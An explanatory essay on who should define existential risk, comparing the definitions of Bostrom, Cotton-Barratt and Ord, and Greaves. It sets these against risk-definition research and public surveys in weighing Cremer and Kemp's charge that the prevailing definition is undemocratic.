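# Does Defining Existential Risk Require Democratic Authorization?

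## What is the dispute over who defines existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on most researchers' definitions, of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the range of good futures still open to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and a small academic and policy field, existential risk studies, has since grown around it. Governments have begun to use the term too. In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, and RAND (2024), a research organisation, published a report for that assessment.

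Which futures count as good is a moral question, and people disagree about it. Critics object that a few philosophers have answered it on everyone's behalf without anyone asking them to. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers in the field, make a prominent version of this objection in *Democratising Risk* (2024). They call it undemocratic to tie a subject that concerns all of humanity to a "niche belief system". The usual reply is that anyone may propose a concept, that a proposal binds nobody, and that democratic control should apply when governments make policy.

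### A small field

The fear that humanity might destroy itself is older than the term "existential risk". *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review commissioned by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, traces the field back to physicists such as Oppenheimer, Szilard and Einstein, who were uneasy about what others might do with their work. Such scientists mostly wanted to warn the public and politicians about particular dangers. Bostrom, then at Yale, grouped nuclear war, engineered viruses, badly programmed superintelligence and many stranger possibilities into a single category, which he called existential risk.

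The definition of existential risk had informal beginnings. Bostrom first presented the material as a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit interested in future technologies. He then announced a longer version in a short online notice, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and invited comments on what he called "existential risks". There was hardly any field to consult and no public procedure to follow. In the paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), he remarked on "how little systematic work" anyone had done in the area.

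Philanthropic money later helped found institutes. Sundaram and Mani date the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford (now closed) to 2005, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge to 2011 and the Future of Life Institute to 2014. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) counted about 10 documents a year in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. The count somewhat overstates the field's size because it includes papers that only mention the terms in passing. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom wrote around 60 percent of the publications. About three quarters of the authors were men, judging by first names, and so were all ten of the most prolific. Sundaram and Mani found no institution in Asia or Africa that works explicitly on existential or global catastrophic risk.

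Newer research on topics such as food security and pandemics mostly still cites the founding texts, and Jehn and colleagues think this is probably for the definitions. A much larger group therefore now uses wording that a handful of people wrote.

### Four definitions

Three researchers, all of whom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute at some point, wrote the four definitions in use.

In 2002 Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and "endurable", while a genocide is local and "terminal" for its victims. He defined existential risks as those that are both global and terminal, where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though he added that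 it would still be extremely horrible.

He also divided existential disasters into four kinds, with names that borrow from T. S. Eliot. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions, and the only kind that requires everybody to die at the outset. In a "crunch", human life goes on but humankind permanently loses the chance to develop into "posthumanity", a condition with capacities far beyond those of present humans. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives only in a narrow and mostly undesirable form. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses the things we value.

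Bostrom revised the wording in a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. There an existential risk is one that could cause the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or could permanently and drastically destroy that life's potential for "desirable future development". "Premature" excludes unavoidable extinction. As Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, and an end at the last physically possible moment is not a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision. "Desirable" makes the appeal to values explicit. Bostrom's 2013 article also ties potential to "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A permanent failure to reach that level counts as an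 existential catastrophe, even if people survive.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord found a gap in the definition of an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the concept leaves out the sort of event its users want to prevent. If it is one, and humanity later escapes, then the loss was never permanent and the label was wrong. The problem, they argue, is that potential comes in degrees. They proposed counting any event that destroys "a large fraction of expected value" as an existential catastrophe. Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

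Greaves makes the "large fraction" more exact by using extinction as the measuring rod. Let V be the expected value of the future as things stand, V(C) its expected value given the event C, and V(X) its expected value if humanity went extinct at once but painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)),

where α is some large fraction; Greaves thinks 90 percent or 50 percent would both be reasonable. To put invented numbers on it, set V at 100 and V(X) at 0. A dictatorship leaves a 1 percent chance of escape, life under it is worth nothing, and an escape would restore everything. V(C) is then 1, the loss is 99, and the takeover qualifies on either threshold. It qualifies even if humanity turns out to be lucky.

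The fourth and shortest definition comes from Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which defines existential risks as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord includes three outcomes: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explains that "humanity" should cover any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, and that effects on animals also count.

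Of these four definitions, Greaves treats Bostrom's 2013 wording and Ord's as essentially equivalent, and argues that "potential", when made precise in the most sensible way, means the same as expected value. On that reading, the later definitions are attempts to express the same idea better. Sundaram and Mani are more cautious and do not describe any current definition as settled or universally adopted.

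### Why "potential" reaches further than extinction

Some people use a much simpler definition. RAND's report uses "existential risk" to mean only human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, gives Bostrom's 2013 definition but confines his review to what could kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord themselves recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what one means, because everybody understands it. The wider term "global catastrophic risk" already covers terrible events that humanity could survive and recover from. It has no agreed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions one proposal of 10 million deaths and another of a tenth of the world's population.

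The philosophers wanted a definition that covered more than extinction because of cases like one from Cotton-Barratt and Ord. In it, a regime with perfect surveillance rules the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last people starve. An extinction-only definition places the catastrophe at the eruption, even though most of the damage happened when the regime took over. Greaves's further examples are a nuclear war that leaves the survivors at subsistence level forever, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can only ever support a far smaller population.

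Defining existential risk as extinction is also too broad in one respect. If *Homo sapiens* gradually evolved into another species, or gave way to successors with equally rich lives, the human species would be gone, but on Greaves's account this need not be terrible.

Under the potential-based definitions, a world full of living people can thus count as an existential catastrophe, and a world without *Homo sapiens* can count as a success. Anyone applying these definitions has to rank possible futures. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define "value" as "whatever it is we care about and want in the world", and much of the dispute is about who "we" refers to.

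### The moral views behind the definitions

Three moral views recur in this dispute. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so additional happy lives add value. Transhumanism holds that it would be good to explore ways of living beyond present human biology, including much longer lives and greater mental powers. Strong longtermism holds that, in many of today's most important choices, effects on the far future matter most. Plain longtermism is a milder view, which Ord's paper *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* describes as a moral outlook that takes humanity's vast future seriously. The critics Cremer and Kemp call work that combines all three views the "techno-utopian approach", a name its targets did not choose.

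The views fit the definitions. If extra happy lives add value and the future could hold trillions of them, then losing that future would be an enormous loss. If posthuman lives could be far better than ours, a "crunch" is a tragedy even for a population that is content. But people can use the term without holding all three views. Greaves observes that the badness of early extinction follows naturally from adding up well-being. It is less clear on theories that judge outcomes by how they affect particular people. She also points to philosophers who think extinction very bad for reasons unrelated to total well-being, and to people who doubt that extinction would be bad but would still call a permanent world dictatorship an existential catastrophe.

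### What makes a definition political?

Critics who say that defining existential risk is a political act may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

They may mean that the definition's wording expresses values, as the phrase "desirable future development" plainly does.

They may mean that the definition affects who gets what. Ord sets aside "many important risks that fall short of this bar", including new dark ages. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, since it would not permanently thwart humankind's potential. An official with a budget for existential risk who took him literally would spend none of it on preventing that war. Whether real budgets follow definitions in this way is an empirical question. A definition can also affect how resources are spent while implying very little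 about the good life. Astronomers have concentrated on tracking asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a proposal to treat 100 metres as the threshold for a possible global catastrophe. Adopting that figure would require a great deal of new telescope work without committing anyone to a view about posthumanity.

Or they may mean that whoever defines the term claims a right to decide for other people or override their objections. Bostrom came close to claiming this right when he wrote that "respect for national sovereignty is not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major existential risk. But a reader can accept his definition without accepting that statement.

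### Three kinds of democratic control

"Democratic" needs the same care, because the public can exercise control at different moments.

Democratic authorization is a mandate that the people affected, or their representatives, give before anyone uses a power. Congress gave such a mandate in 2022 when it ordered the assessment of catastrophic risks. Public input comes during the work and may take the form of surveys, consultations or a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. People who give input influence the result but usually can't stop it. Accountability comes afterwards, when those who used a power must answer for it and others can correct or replace them. Voters can remove a minister this way but not a philosopher, though readers can stop using the philosopher's term.

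Much of what Cremer and Kemp propose is public input. They want to use surveys and deliberation to research what people think about extinction and the far future, and they want the public to help evaluate the field's policy proposals. Requiring a mandate in advance for the concept itself is a considerably stronger demand.

### The argument in premises

In that stronger form, the objection runs as follows.

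1. The prevailing definition of existential risk contains contested values.
2. The definition affects everyone.
3. Whatever affects everyone through contested values needs their authorization.
4. Nobody has given that authorization.
5. So the definition lacks an authorization that it needs.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so a defender has to reject at least one of them.

Against premise 1, a defender can say that the definition leaves open what is valuable. If "value" means whatever we care about, then egalitarians, Catholics and utilitarians can each apply the definition using their own values. A defender could also limit the definition to extinction, as RAND does. This is close to what some critics want. Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of extinction and catastrophe from the ethics of both, which would make the premise false by changing the definition. Greaves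 agrees with the critics that no existing definition apart from premature extinction is purely descriptive, but she is not convinced that a purely descriptive one would be an improvement.

One objection to premise 2 is that these are "scholars, not decision-makers", so a definition they publish in a journal does nothing to a farmer in Bolivia. Cremer and Kemp answer that the scholars are gaining influence quickly and deliberately. They cite a UN Secretary-General's report that mentions existential risks and British prime minister Boris Johnson's reference to Ord. Ord writes that he has advised the UK Prime Minister's Office, the World Economic Forum and the AI company DeepMind. A defender may accept all of this and still ask whether the definition itself had any effect, or whether officials simply wanted advice about pandemics and nuclear weapons.

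Premise 3 is the main moral claim, and defenders object to it most. It resembles the all-affected principle in democratic theory, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, but it extends that principle from decisions to concepts. Taken literally, it would seem to require a mandate for new religious doctrines and for most of political philosophy. It is also impossible to satisfy, because most of the people whom extinction would deprive of a life do not exist yet and cannot authorize anything. Critics can reply that because these people cannot speak for themselves, others can easily claim to speak for them, which is a reason to watch closely anyone who does. They can also narrow the premise so that it applies only once public institutions adopt a concept and act on it.

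Premise 4 is the least disputed. No electorate or parliament was involved when Bostrom wrote his definition in 2002, or when he and his colleagues revised it. A defender might still argue that legislators can authorize a definition later by writing the term into law, as Congress did. The critic can answer that RAND used "existential risk" to mean human extinction in its report for the resulting assessment, so it is far from obvious that Congress endorsed anything about humanity's potential.

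## Does defining a risk involve value judgments?

The critics start from the claim that the prevailing definition of existential risk contains contested values. Researchers who study more ordinary dangers, such as power stations and coal mines, have argued for decades that every definition of risk, even one that looks purely technical, contains values.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues Watson and Hope argued in *Defining risk* (1984) that creating a definition of risk is "a political act", because it expresses the definers' values about which bad consequences matter more. The paper won a prize for the year's best paper in the journal *Policy Sciences*. They also thought that nobody can manage a risk successfully without an explicit and accepted definition, and they offered a framework for handling the value questions systematically. When they applied it to six competing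 energy technologies, the relative riskiness of the six depended on which definition they used.

### How values get into a definition

Fischhoff, in *Risk*, a guide he wrote for a committee of the US National Research Council, later went through the choices in more detail.

An analyst has to decide what counts as a single hazard. Military and civilian nuclear waste can be one problem or two. Lead in the environment may seem worth worrying about even if lead solder in tuna cans, taken alone, does not. Grouping can therefore turn a set of minor hazards into a major one, or the reverse. Bostrom's category of existential risk grouped very different dangers by the outcome they might share, and it separated a nuclear war that ends humanity from one that humanity could recover from.

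The analyst also has to decide which consequences count. A technology may kill some people in explosions and others by slow poisoning, make many more ill, and harm animals and plants. A definition that counts only one kind of harm favours technologies that do damage in many ways. Fischhoff thinks analysts often make this choice inadvertently, by following convention or the limits of an agency's jurisdiction.

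The analyst must also decide how much weight to give each consequence. Suppose one power source kills ten of its own workers a year and nobody else, while another kills two workers and four members of the public. If every death counts equally, the first is more dangerous, by ten to six. But if the analyst counts each public death three times as heavily, on the grounds that workers accepted the danger and were paid for it, the second scores fourteen to the first's ten. The ranking reverses even though the estimated deaths are the same.

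Counting all deaths equally still involves a value judgment, because it is also a way of weighting them. Analysts also use different measures. Some use deaths per year, others deaths per hour of exposure, and others the loss of life expectancy, which gives more weight to the deaths of young people. The average number of deaths per year is the same for a technology that kills ten people every year and one that kills a thousand once a century and nobody otherwise, so anyone who thinks the rare disaster is worse needs a different statistic.

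The analyst must also decide where a technology's effects end. Fischhoff reports that much of the acrimony over the risks of competing energy sources came from disagreement about how to treat the risks of back-up supplies. The analyst must then decide whether to count worry, since living with a hazard can cause stress that damages people's health even if no accident happens. If worry counts, the analyst has to choose between the worry people actually feel and the worry they would feel if they knew the best technical evidence. Counting actual worry penalises technologies that people fear without good reason.

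In *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis*, Fischhoff (2015) extended the point to all formal analysis. He argued that it requires ethical judgment about which outcomes to predict and scientific judgment about which parts of a system to include, and that analyses also "define terms in ways that serve some interests more than others". He still regards them as useful, and observes that they have often improved after critics who disliked a result challenged the assumptions behind it.

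### The coal mines that became safer and more dangerous

Changing the measure of risk can reverse a trend as well as a ranking. Slovic (1997), in *The Risk Game*, took an example from the risk analysts Wilson and Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much less risky as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly riskier as measured by accidental deaths per employee.

Rising productivity explains the difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a thousand miners dig a million tons of coal a year and an average of two die in accidents. Twenty years later, a thousand miners dig two million tons a year and an average of 2.1 die. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 2 to 1.05, while deaths per thousand miners have risen from 2 to 2.1. Both calculations are correct. Wilson and Crouch suggested that deaths per ton is the better measure for a country that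 needs a certain amount of coal, and that deaths per employee may matter more to a labour leader.

Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, concluded from such cases that whoever controls the definition of risk controls which solution looks rational, because changing the definition will probably change which option looks safest or most cost-effective. "Defining risk is thus an exercise in power," he wrote. He repeated the claim in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), adding that worldviews and ideologies influence scientists as well as the public, particularly when scientists are working at the limits of their expertise. Researchers who estimate the chance of human extinction nearly always work at those limits.

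Presentation alone can change decisions. Slovic describes an experiment in which McNeil and three colleagues asked participants to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants read the chances of surviving for various periods, for example that 68 percent of surgery patients live for at least a year. Others read the chances of dying, for example that 32 percent die within a year. In the first group 18 percent chose radiation, compared with 44 percent in the second. The effect was just as strong among physicians. The two descriptions of surgery state the same fact, whereas deaths per ton and deaths per employee are different measures. If people respond this strongly to wording alone, a difference in what a definition measures could well matter too, though the experiment did not test that.

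Slovic goes too far when he says that there is no such thing as "real risk". People's values affect which measure they choose, but they don't affect how many miners died in 1970. Once people have agreed to count deaths per ton, the answer is a fact. Slovic's claim about power also depends on decision-makers relying on a single definition. A labour leader who knows both coal figures can object to the one the government prefers.

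Part of the disagreement is about what sort of concept risk is. Thompson and Dean (1996) assume that all English speakers share the concept and that the disputes are between rival conceptions of it. On the traditional conception, only probability and harm are essential to risk. Whether people accepted a danger voluntarily is incidental, much as colour is incidental to being an eye. On the view they call "contextualist", risk is more like the concept of a game. Games can have opponents, time limits and ways of winning, but none of these is essential. Slovic prefers the contextualist view, partly because it fits how people judge danger. He reports that experts tend to equate riskiness with expected deaths, while the public also considers dread, fairness, controllability, catastrophic potential and the risk to future generations.

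The potential-based definitions of existential risk match neither the public's conception of risk nor the experts'. They give enormous weight to catastrophe and future generations, which the public also weighs more heavily than experts do. But they give no weight to whether anyone consented to a danger or who caused it, so an asteroid and a nuclear war that each killed everybody would count the same.

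### Five futures under four definitions

To show how much difference values make to the definition of existential risk in particular, the table below classifies five possible futures under an extinction-only definition, Bostrom's 2013 definition, Ord's 2020 definition and the expected-value definition. Under the expected-value definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large enough fraction of the value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy.

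The table applies the expected-value definition with each of two valuations of the future, using invented numbers. Both valuations set the future as it stands at 100 and extinction at 0. An event counts as existential if it reduces expected value by more than 50 points on the lower of the thresholds that Greaves considers reasonable, or by more than 90 on the higher one. The "expansive" valuation places most of the future's value in vast numbers of people, advanced technology and posthuman lives. The "modest" valuation places most of it in human beings living together in fairness and security, and adds little for larger populations or greater powers.

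| Scenario | Extinction only | Bostrom's 2013 definition | Ord's definition | Expected value, expansive | Expected value, modest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (loses 100) | Yes (loses 100) |
| A fair, stable society lasts a billion years without major new technology | No | Yes, since it never reaches technological maturity | Depends on what "potential" means | Yes (loses 98) | No (loses 5) |
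| A disaster kills half of humanity, which then recovers | No | No | No | No (loses 1) | No (loses 20) |
| A world dictatorship lasts forever | No | Yes | Yes | Yes (loses 97) | Yes (loses 95) |
| Posthuman descendants replace human beings | Yes, if only *Homo sapiens* counts as human | No, if their development is desirable | No, if they flourish | No (gains 30) | Yes (loses 95) |

The two valuations agree in three of the rows, so people with quite different ideals can often use the expected-value definition together. They agree about the nuclear war, and they agree that a permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe.

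On the expansive valuation, the stable society's billion contented years are a disaster almost as bad as extinction, while on the modest valuation they are close to the best anyone could hope for. The society's people, length of history and level of technology are the same under both valuations, and no further information about them would settle the disagreement.

Bostrom's 2013 article gives an answer because it ties humanity's potential to technological maturity. A reader who sees nothing desirable in such maturity might cite the word "desirable" in his definition to reach the opposite answer.

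Ord's definition is harder to apply here, because a society could leave its potential unused without destroying it. Greaves considers several meanings of "potential". If it means the value of the best future that remains possible, a society that might still change its mind about technology has lost nothing. Greaves rejects this reading partly because it implies that a dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of escape has not lost its potential either. Potential could instead mean the value we would expect if humanity followed the best available course of action. The stable society would again have lost nothing, provided that its members could take up technology whenever they liked. Greaves objects that many of the scenarios people worry about are catastrophic because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. That leaves her with expected value, and with the choice between the last two columns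 of the table.

The two valuations also differ on posthuman descendants. Greaves accepts that successors with equally rich lives could take humanity's place, and adds in a footnote that even replacement by artificial intelligence without any feelings need not be an existential catastrophe, provided that it went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Someone who thinks human relationships and traditions are worth preserving for their own sake will disagree, however good those other lives are.

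Both valuations in the table count people who do not exist yet. Suppose instead that only people alive today matter. The loss from extinction is then the rest of their lives, and a disaster that kills half of them and impoverishes the survivors might cause 60 percent as great a loss. That disaster counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50 percent threshold but not at 90 percent. The recovery makes little difference, because most of the people who would enjoy it have not been born. So a disaster excluded in every column of the table can qualify under a different view about whose lives count.

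### Can a formula leave the values open?

The last two columns of the table use the same formula and differ only in what counts as "value". This supports the defender's reply that the definition leaves "value" unspecified, and that the value judgments come from the people who specify it.

This is mostly right as a description of the formula's wording, and it is an important point for critics to concede. But no one can use the formula to classify the stable society without first filling in the blank. Two researchers who fill it in differently may both say they are working to reduce existential risk while one tries to bring about a future the other is trying to prevent.

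The formula also isn't completely open, because it uses extinction as its benchmark. Greaves acknowledges that this works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, and not everyone thinks it would be. Some people give preventing suffering strong priority over creating happiness. Others believe that humans harm animals so much that the world would be better without us.

The formula gives absurd results for such people. Suppose someone thinks that the future is worth −10 and that extinction, at 0, would be an improvement. With the threshold at 90 percent, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if

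V − V(C) > 0.9 × (−10 − 0) = −9.

An event that changes nothing has a loss of 0, which is greater than −9, so it qualifies. A pessimist of this kind may still want to count a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, but would need a different measure. Greaves leaves open what that measure should be.

Some choices in defining existential risk are not moral ones. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent, so its subjects still reasonably hope to overthrow it. When they discover the truth years later, their estimate of the future's value collapses. One version of the definition counts that discovery as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers a version that counts only the losses an event causes, which makes the takeover the catastrophe, not the discovery. People can disagree about which version to use while agreeing about what makes a future good.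 Greaves also thinks the choice would make no difference to how anyone should spend resources.

Greaves's treatment of permanence is less clearly neutral. She describes a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century and tortures them, after which the world returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of value would be as great as in extinction. Her preferred definition still excludes this case because it requires a permanent loss. She defends the requirement on practical grounds, since the case is unrealistic and the disasters that worry people in the real world would make the whole future worse. But as she says, anyone who narrows a definition in this way relies on their own beliefs about what is valuable as well as what is likely.

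The obvious alternative is to define existential risk as the risk of premature human extinction. Applying this definition doesn't require ranking futures, although users still have to stipulate whether "human" includes successor species. It would therefore remove most of the disagreement about which events qualify. But Greaves points out that people with different values would still disagree about how bad an existential catastrophe was, or whether it was bad at all. Under an evaluative definition, they instead disagree about which events belong in the category, while agreeing that any that do are terrible. She finds neither definition clearly better for discussion.

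### Would measured harm be neutral?

Another way to keep values out is to define risk by measured effects on health, such as deaths and illnesses. Supporters of this approach can point to what happens when public concern sets priorities instead. Slovic himself reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency spent most of its budget on hazardous waste in the years before he wrote, primarily because the public saw it as the country's most serious environmental threat. Experts were more worried than the public about hazards such as indoor air pollution. American society also spent much more to prevent each death from radiation or toxic chemicals than to prevent each death on the roads. Someone at risk from a dull hazard has as much right to protection as someone at risk from a frightening one, but a definition that follows public fears may protect that right less well than one based on measured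 harm.

This is a good argument for counting deaths and illnesses, but it is a moral one. It rests on the claim that this measure protects people's rights more equally, so anyone who accepts the argument has chosen a definition based on values. Someone must also still make the choices Fischhoff described: whether to count deaths or years of life lost, and whether to include illnesses caused by stress.

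Measured harm would be an even weaker basis for defining existential risk. Coal mines produce accident statistics every year, but there is no record of human extinction or a permanent world dictatorship. Counting deaths would distinguish the nuclear war in the table from the disaster that kills half of humanity, but it would not help with the stable society, where nobody dies early and people dispute whether anything has gone wrong.

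The critics are therefore right that the prevailing definition of existential risk contains value judgments, but so does measuring risk by deaths per ton of coal. The prevailing definition is unusual in how much its users have to judge. Choosing between the two coal measures means deciding how to count the same miners' deaths, while applying a potential-based definition means deciding whether a billion years of peace would be a success or a catastrophe. An extinction-only definition leaves that question open, although its users still need values to explain why extinction deserves its own category.

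## Why do critics call the prevailing definition undemocratic?

Cremer and Kemp argue that the prevailing definition is undemocratic because hardly anybody shares its values, and the few who do are gaining influence over decisions that concern everyone. If every definition of risk contains values, that alone can't make this one undemocratic. When they released the first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were criticising their own field.

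### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp trace the prevailing definition to the techno-utopian approach, which combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism. They argue that these views reinforce one another and together give people today an overwhelming duty to bring about a future full of posthuman lives. They cite an estimate by Bostrom that descendants who colonised our supercluster of galaxies and turned its matter into computers could run about 10³⁸ conscious simulated minds every century.

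The critics describe the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that real authors match to varying degrees, much as countries have different versions of capitalism. Finding one researcher who rejects transhumanism therefore doesn't refute them. But if an author can belong to the approach without holding all three views, the rarity of the full combination is weak evidence of how many people could accept the definition.

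Cremer and Kemp count citations to show the approach's influence. By May 2021, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper proposing a different framework had 24. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and the 2018 paper also had much less time to collect citations.

### How unusual are these values?

Cremer and Kemp offer little direct evidence. In one survey, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes. Only some of those philosophers are utilitarians, and fewer still are total utilitarians. For transhumanism, Cremer and Kemp cite a 2007 survey with 760 responses from members of the World Transhumanist Association. Respondents were 90 percent men, with a median age between 30 and 33. The survey covered only people who had joined the association, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that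 nobody knows how many others would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. They gave the same figures in 2021 and 2024.

The critics' conclusion is still plausible, because a combination of three views can't be more common than the least common of them. But they offer no survey for the claim that matters most to the definition. They say only that many people would "likely" find it unintuitive to put a billion years of sustainable, fair life without major new technology in the same category as extinction.

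Psychologists have tried to measure longtermism with a questionnaire, the Longtermism Beliefs Scale. Researchers use it to identify people who are highly concerned about future generations, according to *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*. A grandmother who worries about the climate in 2100 could score high on it without believing that the far future matters more than anything else.

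### What the public thinks about extinction

Better evidence comes from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order. Those who did then said which difference was greater, that between no deaths and 80 percent dead or that between 80 percent dead and everybody dead. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, so someone who counts only deaths should choose it. Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad because it ends humanity's future should choose the second.

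The participants were 1,251 members of the British public, 855 members of the American public, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Each person saw one version of the question. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
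|---|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people, with no further information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| It kills people, but humanity has a wonderful future unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

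The top row supports Cremer and Kemp. People devoted to preventing extinction answered a basic question about what makes it bad very differently from everyone else. Only 28 of them answered this version, but the gap between 86 percent and about 20 percent is too wide for the small sample to explain.

The bottom row supports the defenders. When told that humanity would otherwise enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression, most members of the public agreed with the specialists. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from different expectations about the future, and from people not thinking about it at all. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the average participant expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. Participants were also close to neutral on whether bringing a happy person into existence makes the world better, as total utilitarians firmly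 believe it does.

People can give the majority answer and still value humanity's future. Suppose eight billion people are alive and every death counts equally. A catastrophe that kills 80 percent of them kills 6.4 billion people. Killing the other 1.6 billion would also end humanity's future, so it is the greater loss only if that future is worth more than 4.8 billion present lives. Someone could value the future at four billion lives and still side with the majority.

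The majority answer, that the step from no deaths to 80 percent is the greater one, also implies that this step does more than half the damage of extinction. Under the expected-value definition, with Greaves's 50 percent threshold, that makes it an existential catastrophe unless the definition also requires a permanent loss. If most of the public supplied the values, the definition could awkwardly include disasters from which humanity recovers.

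More recently, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, reported five studies conducted between July 2022 and March 2024 with 2,147 participants, all American except 143 in China. They asked participants in three of the studies whether extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. Between 66 and 70 percent said bad, fewer than one in ten said good, and the rest said neither. The median American in one study thought the world spends 2 percent of its income on reducing the risk and should spend 11 percent.

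How much priority people give to preventing extinction depends heavily on the question. In one study of 185 Americans, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. In another, 251 Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In January 2023, participants given no special instructions weighed extinction against current problems and leaned slightly towards preventing extinction, by 0.54 on a scale from −3 to +3. Two months later, a different group, also given no special instructions, leaned slightly towards current problems on much the same question, by 0.68. It is hard to tell from these results what the public wants, which is a reason to prefer deliberation to surveys alone, as Cremer and Kemp do.

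Coleman and colleagues also trained some participants in expected value for 10 to 15 minutes and asked them to apply it. The training did not change how much they prioritized preventing extinction. This may mean that people's priorities are fairly fixed, but Coleman and colleagues point out that participants may have struggled to apply the lesson to extinction, or may already have been reasoning roughly in terms of expected value.

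The public may care about humanity's future for reasons that total utilitarians don't share. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* that people preferred a long, thinly populated future to a shorter, more crowded one. In one example, the long future had a million people alive at a time for 300,000 years. The researchers suggest that people want humanity to continue for its own sake, apart from the well-being of the people in it.

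Nearly all these questions are about extinction, so they don't show what people think of permanent dictatorship or technological stagnation. Everyday talk about the end of the world is not much help either. The psychologist Matthew Billet told the German broadcaster DW that some people use the phrase for human extinction, others for the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others for the destruction of the planet. ORI's *The End of the World*, a research programme that began in May 2025, plans nationally representative surveys. Its project description calls the existing scientific literature "scanty".

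### Values behind an abstract word

Defenders can say that none of this matters if the definition leaves "value" and "potential" open, since members of the public could then fill in their own values. Cremer and Kemp reply that researchers fill in techno-utopian values without saying so.

Cremer and Kemp's main example is Ord's *The Precipice*, whose last chapter focuses on expansion into space and the transformation of human beings. Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as existential, which Cremer and Kemp take to mean a permanent return to life without agriculture. They say he doesn't explain why such a life would be so terrible for someone who values virtue, freedom or equality. But without agriculture the Earth could feed only a small fraction of its present population, and many people with no interest in posthumanity would call that a catastrophe, which weakens the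 example.

Critics have a better example in what Ord calls "desired dystopias". These include a world whose ideology has led people to "completely renounce further technological progress". Ord's short definition leaves open whether a stable society without new technology has lost its potential, but with this example he comes close to saying that it has, at least if an ideology has corrupted its choices.

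Cremer and Kemp think the definition in Bostrom's 2013 article has one advantage over more abstract ones. It openly ties humanity's potential to technological maturity, so readers can see the value judgment and reject it. With a more abstract definition, even the researcher may not notice the judgment. They also don't think humanity can make itself safe first and decide what its potential is later, as Ord proposes, because identifying a dystopia already requires a view about which societies are good. They grant that some dangers, such as an asteroid strike, would be bad on almost any view.

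The abstract definitions are also vague about how severe a loss must be, how likely it must be to last, and how probable the event must be before researchers take it seriously. Greaves's formula deals with severity but leaves the other two questions open. This vagueness has already confused journalists, who, according to Cremer and Kemp, repeatedly report Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a one-in-six chance of extinction.

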